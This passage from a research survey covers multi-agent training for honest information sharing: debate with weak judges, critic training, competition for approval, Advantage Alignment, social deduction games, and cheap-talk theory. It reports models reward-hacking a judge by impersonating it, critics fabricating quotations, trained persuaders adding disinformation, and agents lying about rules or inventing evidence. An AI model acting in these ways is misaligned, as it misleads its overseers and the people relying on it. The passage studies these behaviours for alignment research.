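A language-model judge that could read the story scored about 93 percent, so the debates recovered much of what the judge was missing. Khan and colleagues then made the speakers more persuasive by having each write up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where no opponent could answer the speaker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a related finding that, in consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

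*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, but it did not beat letting the judge read the text. On tasks without hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone.

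In another test, the models chose which answer to defend. When a model argued alone, the judge believed it as readily when its answer was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones.

These results fit the disclosure result, but the experiments were designed to meet its conditions. A program verified the quotations, the debaters were assigned opposing sides, and both had read the whole story. The debaters also had not been trained with rewards for winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) added that training, using the same kind of stories, and reported that judges became more accurate. An earlier attempt at such training had brought no significant improvement.

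### What a trained critic learns

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition mathematics, using a much weaker model as judge. A solver writes a solution, and a critic reads it and argues that the answer is wrong. The judge then votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's is 1 − r. One network plays both roles, and the judge stays fixed throughout. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

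The critic was meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Without a critic, the solver soon began inserting remarks in which it posed as the judge or a critic. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell.

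With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. A solver rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3 percent. The two-point gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues emphasize that it lasted more than its size. A developer who lacks the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

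The critic itself did not become honest. Under one version of its instructions, it was supposed to put the truth before winning and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to make the strongest case against the solution. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, and others were quibbles about the problem's wording. When the researchers weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question.

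Rewards also overrode bad instructions. Solvers told to give wrong answers did so at first, but training brought them to about the same peak accuracy as the other solvers, because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is encouraging for solvers and worrying for critics, since in both cases the final behaviour depended on the reward rather than the prompt.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accept that the critic may lie. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they plan to keep only the solver's first answer after training. But the solver and the critic are the same network, so discarding the critic's messages does not remove what the network learned by writing them. The experiment did not test whether the critic's habits appear outside that role.

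The main weakness was the judge's ability to follow the argument. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but ruled out longer explanations of subtle errors. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the true verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, although in a parallel run it had learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, so it could identify the right verdict and still have trouble convincing the judge.

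With the weakened judge, letting the solver rebut the critique raised its accuracy nearly to the level it reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. However, there seems to be a limit to how weak the judge can be. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Their paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones.

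In the mathematics experiment, all three models could read the whole problem, so the critic could reveal an error it had found but not a document that only it had seen. The result supports competition as a way of exposing mistakes. The best evidence on whether competition also reveals facts that a judge cannot see still comes from the debates about stories.

### Rivalry between teams

Agents can compete as teams while sharing a reward within each team, as in *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020). Each team had two small neural networks. One saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, and the other knew which two of these attributes the team had to name. They exchanged symbols with no preset meaning, so they had to invent a language. Both earned R points for a correct answer and lost 10R for a wrong one.

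The researchers introduced rivalry in several ways. In one, they linked the rewards, so that a team that was wrong when the other was right lost 100R instead of 10R. In another, they let each team overhear the other's conversation during training. At test time, each team worked alone on new objects. The table shows each team's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs, with the mean of the two teams in the last column.

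| Training | Better team | Other team | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate teams | 57.8 | 38.3 | 48 |
| Linked rewards | 68.5 | 43.8 | 56 |
| Overhearing | 65.7 | 23.1 | 44 |
| Linked rewards and overhearing | 78.3 | 28.3 | 53 |

Liang and colleagues emphasise the winning teams, which improved by as much as 20 points over the better of two separate teams. The winners' messages also had a closer statistical connection to their partners' answers, so the agents seem to have communicated better. A single team trained alone scored 45.6 percent, but comparing the winners with that team is less fair, because picking the better of two teams raises the score even without competition.

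Much of the winners' gain came at the losers' expense. Across both teams, linking the rewards added about 8 points, while overhearing alone subtracted about 4. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 11 to 29 points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Overhearing also gives a team extra information as well as a rival, which makes it hard to say how much competition itself contributed.

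The losing teams may not matter to a developer who can train several and keep the best one. The design also supports the case for joint reward as much as the case against it, because the agents who had to share information were always partners. Their rivals never sent them deliberately misleading messages.

Zero-sum self-play can also teach language models to reason. In the SPIRAL framework, as Kenton and colleagues describe it, models learn by playing zero-sum games over many turns. The rules of each game determine the winner, so players can't win by fooling a judge, but they also have no third party to inform. A player that hides its position from an opponent may be reasoning well, so progress in such games is not evidence that competition makes agents disclose what they know.

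### When rivals compete for approval

The main evidence against the competitive view comes from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience when selling products, campaigning for election candidates and posting about news on social media. In each case, the model received a factual source, such as a product description, and wrote two competing messages from it. Twenty people, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini, then commented on the messages and each chose one.

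El and Zou used one training method that fine-tuned the model to imitate the messages that the majority preferred, and another that also trained it to predict the audience's comments. In the table, "gain" is how far the trained model's win rate against the original model exceeded 50 percent, in percentage points. The other columns give the percentage of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, found misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for elections and social media).

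| Setting and model | False claims before | Imitation: gain | False claims after | With comments: gain | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3 | 6.3 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7 | 2.4 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8 | 2.8 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

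False claims became more common in ten of the twelve cases, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description named no material. In a post about a bombing, it put the death toll at 80, when the article's figure was at least 78. Populist language also rose in the campaign messages, as did encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts, for both models under both methods.

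The increases look larger in relative terms. The abstract's 188.6 percent increase in disinformation is for Qwen on social media, where the rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. Llama's 6.3-point gain in sales came with a 5.7 percent relative rise in deceptive marketing, and the 14 percent rise came with a 5.9-point gain in sales.

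Winning and lying are also less closely linked than the title implies. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Because El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, some of the change may come from fine-tuning on the models' own writing rather than the pressure to win. Still, the gains extended beyond simulated people. Human participants choosing between sales pitches by the trained and original Llama models picked the trained model's in 56.2 percent of cases.

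The disclosure result would not have predicted honesty here, because at least one of its conditions clearly was not met. The audience saw only the messages, so it could not check any claim against the source. The seller faced no penalty for a false claim about silicone. In the debates about stories, the quotation checker would have left such a claim unsupported.

The rivals' interests were not opposed in the right way either. Both wanted the audience's vote, but they were promoting the same product or candidate, so neither would have gained by revealing that it was poor. They also had no chance to reply to each other. In the example of the five reports, this is like two advocates for Y competing to present it more attractively, so the buyer hears two pitches for Y without learning why X is better.

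Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that this second failure matters even when the facts can be checked. Without using a critic, they showed the judge two solutions to the same mathematics problem and rewarded the one it preferred. The solver learned to fool the judge faster than it did without competition. The trained critic helped because its reward depended on finding fault with the solution, whereas a second solver only had to produce a solution that looked better.

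Real markets fall in between. A company selling a competing watch case has a reason to expose a false claim about silicone, and a customer can read the specifications or return the product. A more realistic test of the disclosure result would give the sellers different products, let each reply to the other, and show the audience both product descriptions.

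## The case for training cooperation among selfish and hostile players

Supporters of a third view want agents to train both with partners that gain by misleading them, which joint-reward training lacks, and with partners they could gain by trusting, which debate lacks. They argue that an agent will keep cooperating under pressure only if it has learned in training when cooperation is unsafe. Each agent is still rewarded only for its own results, and it learns to cooperate because cooperating with the right partners brings it more reward.

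Untrained language models do not reliably tell the two situations apart. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), models could contribute to a common goal, but their scripted partners made every contribution a loss. No model stopped contributing entirely, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Yet *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently refuse to cooperate in one-shot social dilemmas. The options' labels can also matter. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models nearly always cooperated when the options were labeled "Cooperate" and "Defect", but not when they were labeled "Circle" and "Square".

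### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two agents play several rounds, each time choosing simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. For agents with private information, cooperating could mean reporting it honestly and defecting could mean withholding it. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) gives each agent 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 points and the other gets none.

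The table compares three agents. One always cooperates, one always defects, and the third plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's previous move. Each row shows what one agent earns in ten rounds against each partner.

| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 0 | 30 |
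| Always defects | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat earns as much as unconditional cooperation with friendly partners, and it loses only the first round to a defector. If a share p of an agent's partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, then on average tit-for-tat earns 30p + 9(1 − p) and always defecting earns 14p + 10(1 − p). Tit-for-tat earns more when p exceeds 1/17, or about 6 percent.

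Adding unconditional cooperators can reverse this result. When all three types of partner are equally common, the defector averages 24.7 points, tit-for-tat 23 and the unconditional cooperator 20. The defector wins because it scores 50 points against every partner that never retaliates. A training pool with too many unconditional cooperators can therefore teach agents to exploit others.

### Why ordinary training leads to greed

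In ordinary multi-agent RL, each agent treats its partner's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. Suppose Agent 2 cooperates 70 percent of the time whatever Agent 1 does. Agent 1 averages 2.1 points a round by cooperating and 3.8 by defecting, so training makes it defect more often. The same happens to Agent 2. Cooperation would earn more points if each agent answered defection with defection, but neither has learned to do that. Once both always defect, an agent that cooperates alone loses points.

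Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in self-play, and every model also became greedy, in the prisoner's dilemma and in two games about dividing goods. They used a version of GRPO, a standard RL method that compares each attempt with similar attempts. To make the prisoner's dilemma harder to recognise, they removed its name and called the options A and B.

One of these, Trust-and-Split, includes private information. Two players receive different hands from rock, paper and scissors, and each sees only its own. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1. A player with paper doesn't know whether it has won until it learns whether the other has rock or scissors. Each player sends one message, then both propose at the same time how many coins to take. A fixed rule divides the coins according to the proposals.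 Both players see the hands and proposals before the next round, and a game lasts ten rounds.

If the players report their hands honestly and leave all the coins to the winner, the winner earns 100 points and the loser nothing, an average of 50. If both ask for every coin, they get five each, so the winner earns 50 points and the loser 5, an average of 27.5. The player with the losing hand can gain 5 points by being greedy, but this lowers the other player's score by 50. Because the players are equally likely to win each round, both do better over a whole game if neither is greedy.

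After ordinary training, the agents told each other their hands truthfully and then asked for all the coins. The shared information no longer helped either agent, because neither acted on it. Lying would also have gained them nothing, since the partner would have asked for everything anyway.

### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

Opponent shaping addresses this problem by training an agent to account for how its actions will affect its partner's later behaviour. LOLA, the first such algorithm, calculates how an action will change the partner's next training update. Agents trained with it can learn tit-for-tat, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of network parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced a rule that requires less computation, which Piche and colleagues adapted.

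The rule uses each agent's advantage, the amount by which its reward from a given round onwards exceeds the average in comparable games. Piche and colleagues compare games that share the same random events, such as the hands in Trust-and-Split, so that a lucky hand does not look like a good decision. Write A₁(t) for Agent 1's advantage in round t and A₂(t) for Agent 2's. Ordinary RL makes Agent 1's action more likely when A₁(t) is positive. Advantage Alignment instead uses

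credit₁(t) = A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × [γ × A₁(t − 1) + γ² × A₁(t − 2) + …].

The sum in brackets measures how well earlier rounds went for Agent 1. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the added term. With β = 0, the rule is the same as ordinary RL.

In words, an action that helps the partner gets extra credit if things have been going well for the agent, and loses credit if they have been going badly. Take the prisoner's dilemma with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the values that Piche and colleagues used. Suppose that in round 2 cooperating gives Agent 1 an advantage of −1 and Agent 2 an advantage of 3. If round 1 gave Agent 1 an advantage of 2, its credit for cooperating is

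−1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.43,

so cooperation becomes more likely. If Agent 1's advantage in round 1 was −2, the credit is −3.43 and cooperation becomes less likely. Ordinary RL would use −1 in both cases and discourage cooperation each time. The rule pushes an agent towards something like tit-for-tat, although nobody tells it to retaliate. For larger groups, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version that adds one such term for every other agent.

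### Payoffs against cooperative and greedy players

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this rule in self-play. In half the games, it played against saved earlier versions of itself. They repeated the training with eight random seeds (different random starting conditions) and compared the results with two other types of agent. Greedy agents were trained in the ordinary selfish way, and joint-reward agents were trained the same way except that each agent's reward was the sum of both agents' rewards. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

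| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Joint reward | Joint reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Joint reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Joint reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Joint training can fail when the partner changes. Agents trained on a joint reward cooperated almost perfectly with one another, but against greedy agents they earned less than two greedy agents earn together. Advantage Alignment agents lost far less to greedy partners.

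Advantage Alignment agents also earned less among themselves than joint-reward agents did. If agents met only their own kind and greedy agents, the joint-reward agents would have the higher average until nearly half of their partners were greedy. The main reply is that the number of greedy agents depends on how others treat them. A greedy agent earns 50.6 points against a joint-reward partner, slightly more than the 49.9 it could earn by cooperating. Against an Advantage Alignment partner it earns only 30, while two Advantage Alignment agents earn 41.6 each. Other agents therefore have a small incentive to be greedy with joint-reward agents and a larger one to cooperate with Advantage Alignment agents.

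Part of the gap between 41.6 and 49.9 comes from two of the eight training runs, which failed and ended in greedy play. If both averaged 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46.

Advantage Alignment agents also exploited partners that did not retaliate, as the 44.9 to 37.1 result shows. Their selfish reward gave them no reason to spare such partners. The gap in scores was larger in another game, where the agents divided hats, books and balls and each knew how much the other valued them. The trained agents averaged 134 points when paired with an unconditional cooperator, which averaged 102.7.

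A harder test is to train a new agent specifically to exploit a fixed one. Piche and colleagues first did this against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After roughly 50 training steps, the new agent began to gain at GPT-OSS-120B's expense. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano had a similar result. Ordinary selfish training had produced honest reports in self-play, where lies were useless, but it produced lies when the partner accepted them.

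When the new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because greed earned it less. This is stronger evidence than the games against ready-made greedy agents, since the new agent could search for a weakness. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

### From reading opponents to cooperating with them

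Advantage Alignment builds the partner's reaction into the training rule. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that ordinary RL can also lead to cooperation if the training partners are varied enough. Their agents are small neural networks that play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and remember the whole game. A lone cooperator gets −1, a lone defector gets 2, two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. These payoffs are twice those of the supplier game with w = −½.

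Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed opponent. A fixed opponent has five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The learning agent must infer which kind of opponent it faces from the opponent's moves alone and adapt during the game. This is called in-context learning because the network's parameters do not change.

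With these payoffs, cooperating always lowers an agent's score by 1 point in the current round, and a partner's cooperation always raises it by 2. For an agent looking one round ahead, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the partner will cooperate next time by more than 50 percentage points. Tit-for-tat meets this condition, but a fixed opponent with random probabilities of cooperating has only a one-in-eight chance of meeting it in any given situation. Defection is therefore usually the better reply to such opponents, and the agent has to recognise the exceptions.

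Weis and colleagues then separated the process into steps. They first trained an agent only against fixed opponents. It learned to identify each opponent and move towards the best reply within a game. They then froze this agent and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner but keeps the larger share of the gains.

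Suppose an extorter cooperates 80 percent of the time after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. A partner that always cooperates averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 points a round, while the extorter averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A partner that always defects soon gets nothing. An adaptable partner will therefore cooperate despite the unequal split, so its ability to adapt lets the extorter exploit it.

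Finally, Weis and colleagues made two extorters play each other. Each returned its partner's cooperation and withheld its own when the partner defected, so both had a reason to cooperate more. Both became more cooperative within a game, and training then reinforced the change. In the full mixed pool, all these pressures act at once. The fixed opponents keep the agents adaptable, their adaptability exposes them to extortion, and mutual extortion pushes them towards cooperation.

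Weis and colleagues ran two ablations (experiments that remove part of a method to test its effect). In one, they removed the fixed opponents, and the agents learned to defect. In the other, they kept the mixed pool but told each agent at the start whether it faced a learning agent and, if not, what its opponent's probabilities were. The agents again learned to defect. An agent with this information can use a set reply to each opponent and doesn't need to adapt during the game, so other learning agents have no adaptation to shape. In these experiments, cooperation therefore required both a varied pool and agents that had to discover for themselves whom they were facing.

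The evidence for the individual steps is less consistent than this account suggests. Weis and colleagues used two training methods, and both led to cooperation in the mixed pool. But when they paired extorters trained with the more conventional method, A2C, some runs moved towards cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection. For the other method, the ablation that removed the fixed opponents also changed the pretraining data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing them.

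Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale to large language models, which already adapt in context and learn from varied data, but they tested it only on tiny networks that played one game and exchanged no messages.

### Sharing information while an impostor listens

Hidden-role games come closer to the problem of private information, because players must talk in front of an enemy they cannot identify. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks while an impostor tries to kill them unseen. When a player reports a body, the survivors discuss what happened and vote on whom to eject. Each crewmate knows only what it has seen, and the impostor hears the whole discussion and can lie in it.

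Winning or losing says little about which messages helped, so Sarkar and colleagues added two training signals. Listeners learn to assign a high probability to the true impostor. Speakers receive

r = B(after) − B(before),

where B is the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates assign to the true impostor. If a message raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.5 for two crewmates and leaves the third unchanged, its reward is 0.5. Unlike CoSIR's message scores, this reward depends on what the actual listeners believe and does not check whether a message is true.

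The untrained models won less than 20 percent of their games. Crewmates trained with both signals won twice as often as those trained with RL on the game's ordinary rewards alone. Most of the improvement came from learning to listen, and rewarding speech added relatively little. Sarkar and colleagues then trained impostors to lower B, alternating with further training of the crewmates. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 percent, depending on the run, so they held up well against opponents trained to mislead them.

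Although training alongside a lying impostor made the crewmates better at winning, it did not make them honest. They often invented evidence to persuade the others to vote out the real impostor, which Sarkar and colleagues consider potentially dangerous outside the game. The crewmates could also be gullible. Those who had not seen the murder tended to support what others claimed, so an impostor that copied the crewmates' way of speaking sometimes managed to blame an innocent player.

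The crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail against an impostor that knew the rule or alongside a crewmate that didn't. Private codes in Hanabi have the same problem. Sarkar and colleagues kept the whole team from adopting such a rule by holding one crewmate's behaviour fixed.

Crewmates also risk little by being honest in public in this game, because the impostor already knows who it is. In Avalon, another hidden-role game, a player called Merlin knows who the evil players are and has to guide his side without revealing his role. If the evil side fails to win in the usual way, it can still win by identifying Merlin. An agent that reported everything would help its enemies, so Avalon is a better test of whether an agent can share selectively.

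Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on Avalon and similar games against fixed language-model opponents. When they rewarded only wins, progress was unreliable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. Rewarding correct guesses about hidden roles worked better. In Avalon, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at identifying each player's side rose from about 55 to 78 percent. The model made these guesses from game transcripts, so the result shows that a model can learn to read other players, which is only part of what it needs to decide what to tell them.

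Practice with deception also teaches models to deceive. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a single model played both the villagers and the werewolves hiding among them, and was rewarded for winning. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent, and they increasingly posed as villagers with plausible roles. As with the critic in debate training, the network that learns to mislead others is the same one that will later be asked to cooperate.

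### Opponents in training and in tests

This view depends on whether agents learn to recognise unsafe partners in general or only to handle the opponents they have met. Piche and colleagues trained agents only with current and earlier versions of themselves, and even this limited variety had mixed effects. Removing the earlier versions led back to greedy play in the game with hats, books and balls, but made little difference in Trust-and-Split, where agents averaged 42.1 points without them and 41.3 with them. The alignment term mattered in all three games, so the results are stronger evidence for teaching agents to respond to their partners' behaviour than for variety alone.

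The ready-made exploiters were also fairly simple. The greedy agents in Trust-and-Split asked for too many coins but, according to Piche and colleagues, reported their hands honestly. Only the agents trained to exploit a particular partner had an incentive to find useful lies. Those attacking the Advantage Alignment agent trained for about 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 48 hours for their target, so an attacker with more training might still succeed. The game also reveals both hands after every round, so a lie can work only once before the partner finds out. In many real settings, an agent might never learn that its partner had lied.

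*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists 13 preset strategies for testing models in the prisoner's dilemma. One, suspicious tit-for-tat, defects in the first round and then copies its partner. When it meets ordinary tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3, although each would have cooperated with a cooperative partner. Another, called gradual, punishes defection by defecting for longer and longer runs. The fixed opponents in the mixed pool remember only one round, so none of them could escalate in this way. Weis and colleagues trained an exploiter against the agent produced in their first step, not against the finished cooperators.

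Hide-and-seek tests play against unfamiliar opponents more directly. In the version used in *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), each player chooses between two actions. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. Over 50 rounds against a familiar opponent, the original Qwen2.5-7B averaged −13.5 as seeker and −14.4 as hider. Fine-tuning on recorded games raised these scores to 2.3 and −1.2. Against GPT-5.4, which was not among its training opponents, the trained model scored 1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider. The game is zero-sum, so it measures skill at predicting opponents' choices rather than cooperation, but conditional cooperation depends on that skill.

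Xie and colleagues also found that a model trained with descriptions of its opponents predicted their moves much less accurately without them. Leaving the descriptions out of half the training examples reduced this error by about 32 percent. This agrees with the ablation in which Weis and colleagues identified each opponent. In both cases, agents learned less about reading opponents when they were given information about them during training.

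Reciprocity also depends on the same partners meeting again. All the successful prisoner's dilemma agents had at least ten rounds to reward or punish each other. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation based on repeated play deteriorates sharply when the other players vary. An agent that shares information once with a stranger cannot punish a lie, so tit-for-tat gives it little protection.

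Attackers can also use opponent shaping. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents steered learning opponents towards outcomes that maximised the agents' own payoffs in some games, and towards mutual benefit in others. An agent that keeps learning from its partners after deployment may therefore be open to manipulation by a partner trained to exploit that learning.

Advantage Alignment needs about as much computing as ordinary RL in the same games, roughly 6 hours per run for the prisoner's dilemma and 48 for Trust-and-Split. Its larger problem is unreliability. Two of eight runs were greedy, and all three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, with the settings chosen for Qwen broke down and produced malformed output. Training with the mixed pool requires many games. One of the two methods used 800,000 games of 100 rounds, with 200,000 for pretraining and 20,000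 in each of 30 training phases, although players had only two moves to choose from. Advantage Alignment also requires access to the partner's advantages during training, though not afterwards. Developers have this access in self-play but would not normally have it for another company's agent.

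## How much conflict of interest information sharing survives

Agents trained on a joint reward have no conflict of interest, agents trained through debate are fully opposed, and selfish players trained together fall somewhere in between. Most deployed agents will also fall in between, so it matters whether information sharing declines gradually as interests diverge or stops abruptly. In the standard economic model of cheap talk, it declines gradually at first, then stops well before the agents' interests are fully opposed.

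### A biased adviser

Suppose Agent 1 knows how many parts a factory will need next month, and Agent 2 places the order. The need is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1,000. Agent 2 wants to order exactly what the factory needs, but Agent 1 would like 50 extra parts in stock. Agent 1 can say anything without penalty, and Agent 2 cannot check whether it is true.

If Agent 2 believed exact reports, Agent 1 would add 50 to each of them. Agent 2 could foresee this and subtract 50, so Agent 1 would add 100 instead, and so on. Vague reports avoid this problem. If Agent 1 can say only "low", "medium" or "high", the smallest exaggeration is a jump to the next category, which often leads to an order further from the one it wants than an honest report would.

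Crawford and Sobel provide the model for working out how vague the reports must be. Measure parts in thousands, and write θ for the need, y for the order and b for the extra amount that Agent 1 wants (its bias). Agent 2 loses (y − θ)² and Agent 1 loses (y − θ − b)². Because all needs are equally likely, Agent 2 responds to each message by ordering the midpoint of the range it stands for. At a cut point aᵢ between two ranges, Agent 1 must find both messages equally good. The order it wants, aᵢ + b, therefore lies halfway between the two midpoints:

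aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging this gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b,

so each range is 4b longer than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the first has length a₁, their lengths must add up to the whole scale:

N × a₁ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

The first range has positive length only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The agents can use at most N distinct messages, where N is the largest whole number that meets this condition.

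With a bias of 50 parts, b = 0.05. Three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four give 1.2. The first range has length (1 − 0.6)/3 = 0.133 and the second is 0.2 longer, so the cut points are 0.133 and 0.467.

| Factory's need | Agent 1's message | Agent 2's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 133 | Low | 67 |
| 133 to 467 | Medium | 300 |
| 467 to 1,000 | High | 733 |

If the factory needs 400 parts, Agent 1 wants an order of 450. Saying "medium" leads to an order of 300, which is 150 too low for Agent 1, and saying "high" leads to an order of 733, which is 283 too high. Agent 1 therefore truthfully says "medium".

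The next table shows the effect of increasing the bias. Without a message, Agent 2 would always order 500 parts. The last column shows how much of Agent 2's average squared error the messages remove.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

Agent 1 needs at least two messages to share information, because a single message that it always sends conveys none. Two messages are possible only if 4b is below 1, so sharing ends at b = 1/4.

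At that point, the two agents still share a good deal of interest in communicating. If the factory needs 100 parts and Agent 1 wants 350, both would prefer an order of 300 to the uninformed order of 500. But suppose Agent 2 expects to hear "low" whenever the need is below 300. It would then order 150 after "low" and 650 after "high", and Agent 1 would say "low" only for needs below 150. If Agent 2 adjusts to this, the cutoff for saying "low" falls to 75, then to 37.5, and eventually Agent 1 stops saying "low" at all.

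The bias also hurts Agent 1. Its average loss is Agent 2's average loss plus b², or 0.0184 with three messages at b = 0.05. If Agent 1 always told the exact truth and Agent 2 believed it, Agent 1 would lose only 0.0025. An adviser with a mild bias would therefore benefit from being unable to lie, if its listener knew this. This supports the hope that joint-reward training makes honesty a habit. However, once the listener trusts the adviser, the adviser gains by exaggerating, so further training on its own reward would work against that habit.

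Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but supplied a correct proof, so the theorem stands. The formula gives a maximum, and agents may communicate less than it allows. If Agent 2 ignores every message, Agent 1 has no reason to send informative ones, and if the messages are uninformative, Agent 2 is right to ignore them. Agents can get stuck this way even when their interests are identical.

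### When one agent's gain is the other's loss

In a zero-sum game, cheap talk does not raise the listener's average score in equilibrium. Let V be the best average score the listener can get without any message. The listener can ignore what it hears, so it scores at least V. The sender gains whatever the listener loses, so if the listener scored more than V, the sender would switch to random messages, which would hold the listener to V at most. The listener therefore scores exactly V.

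This holds for any zero-sum game with free, unverifiable messages, regardless of what the players know or how skilled they are. It does not contradict the result about rival advocates, because they addressed a judge who could check their evidence and had no stake in which side won.

### Agents that invent a language

These results concern equilibria and do not show whether agents learn to reach them. To test this, researchers have given small neural networks a channel of symbols with no preset meaning and observed whether the networks start using it.

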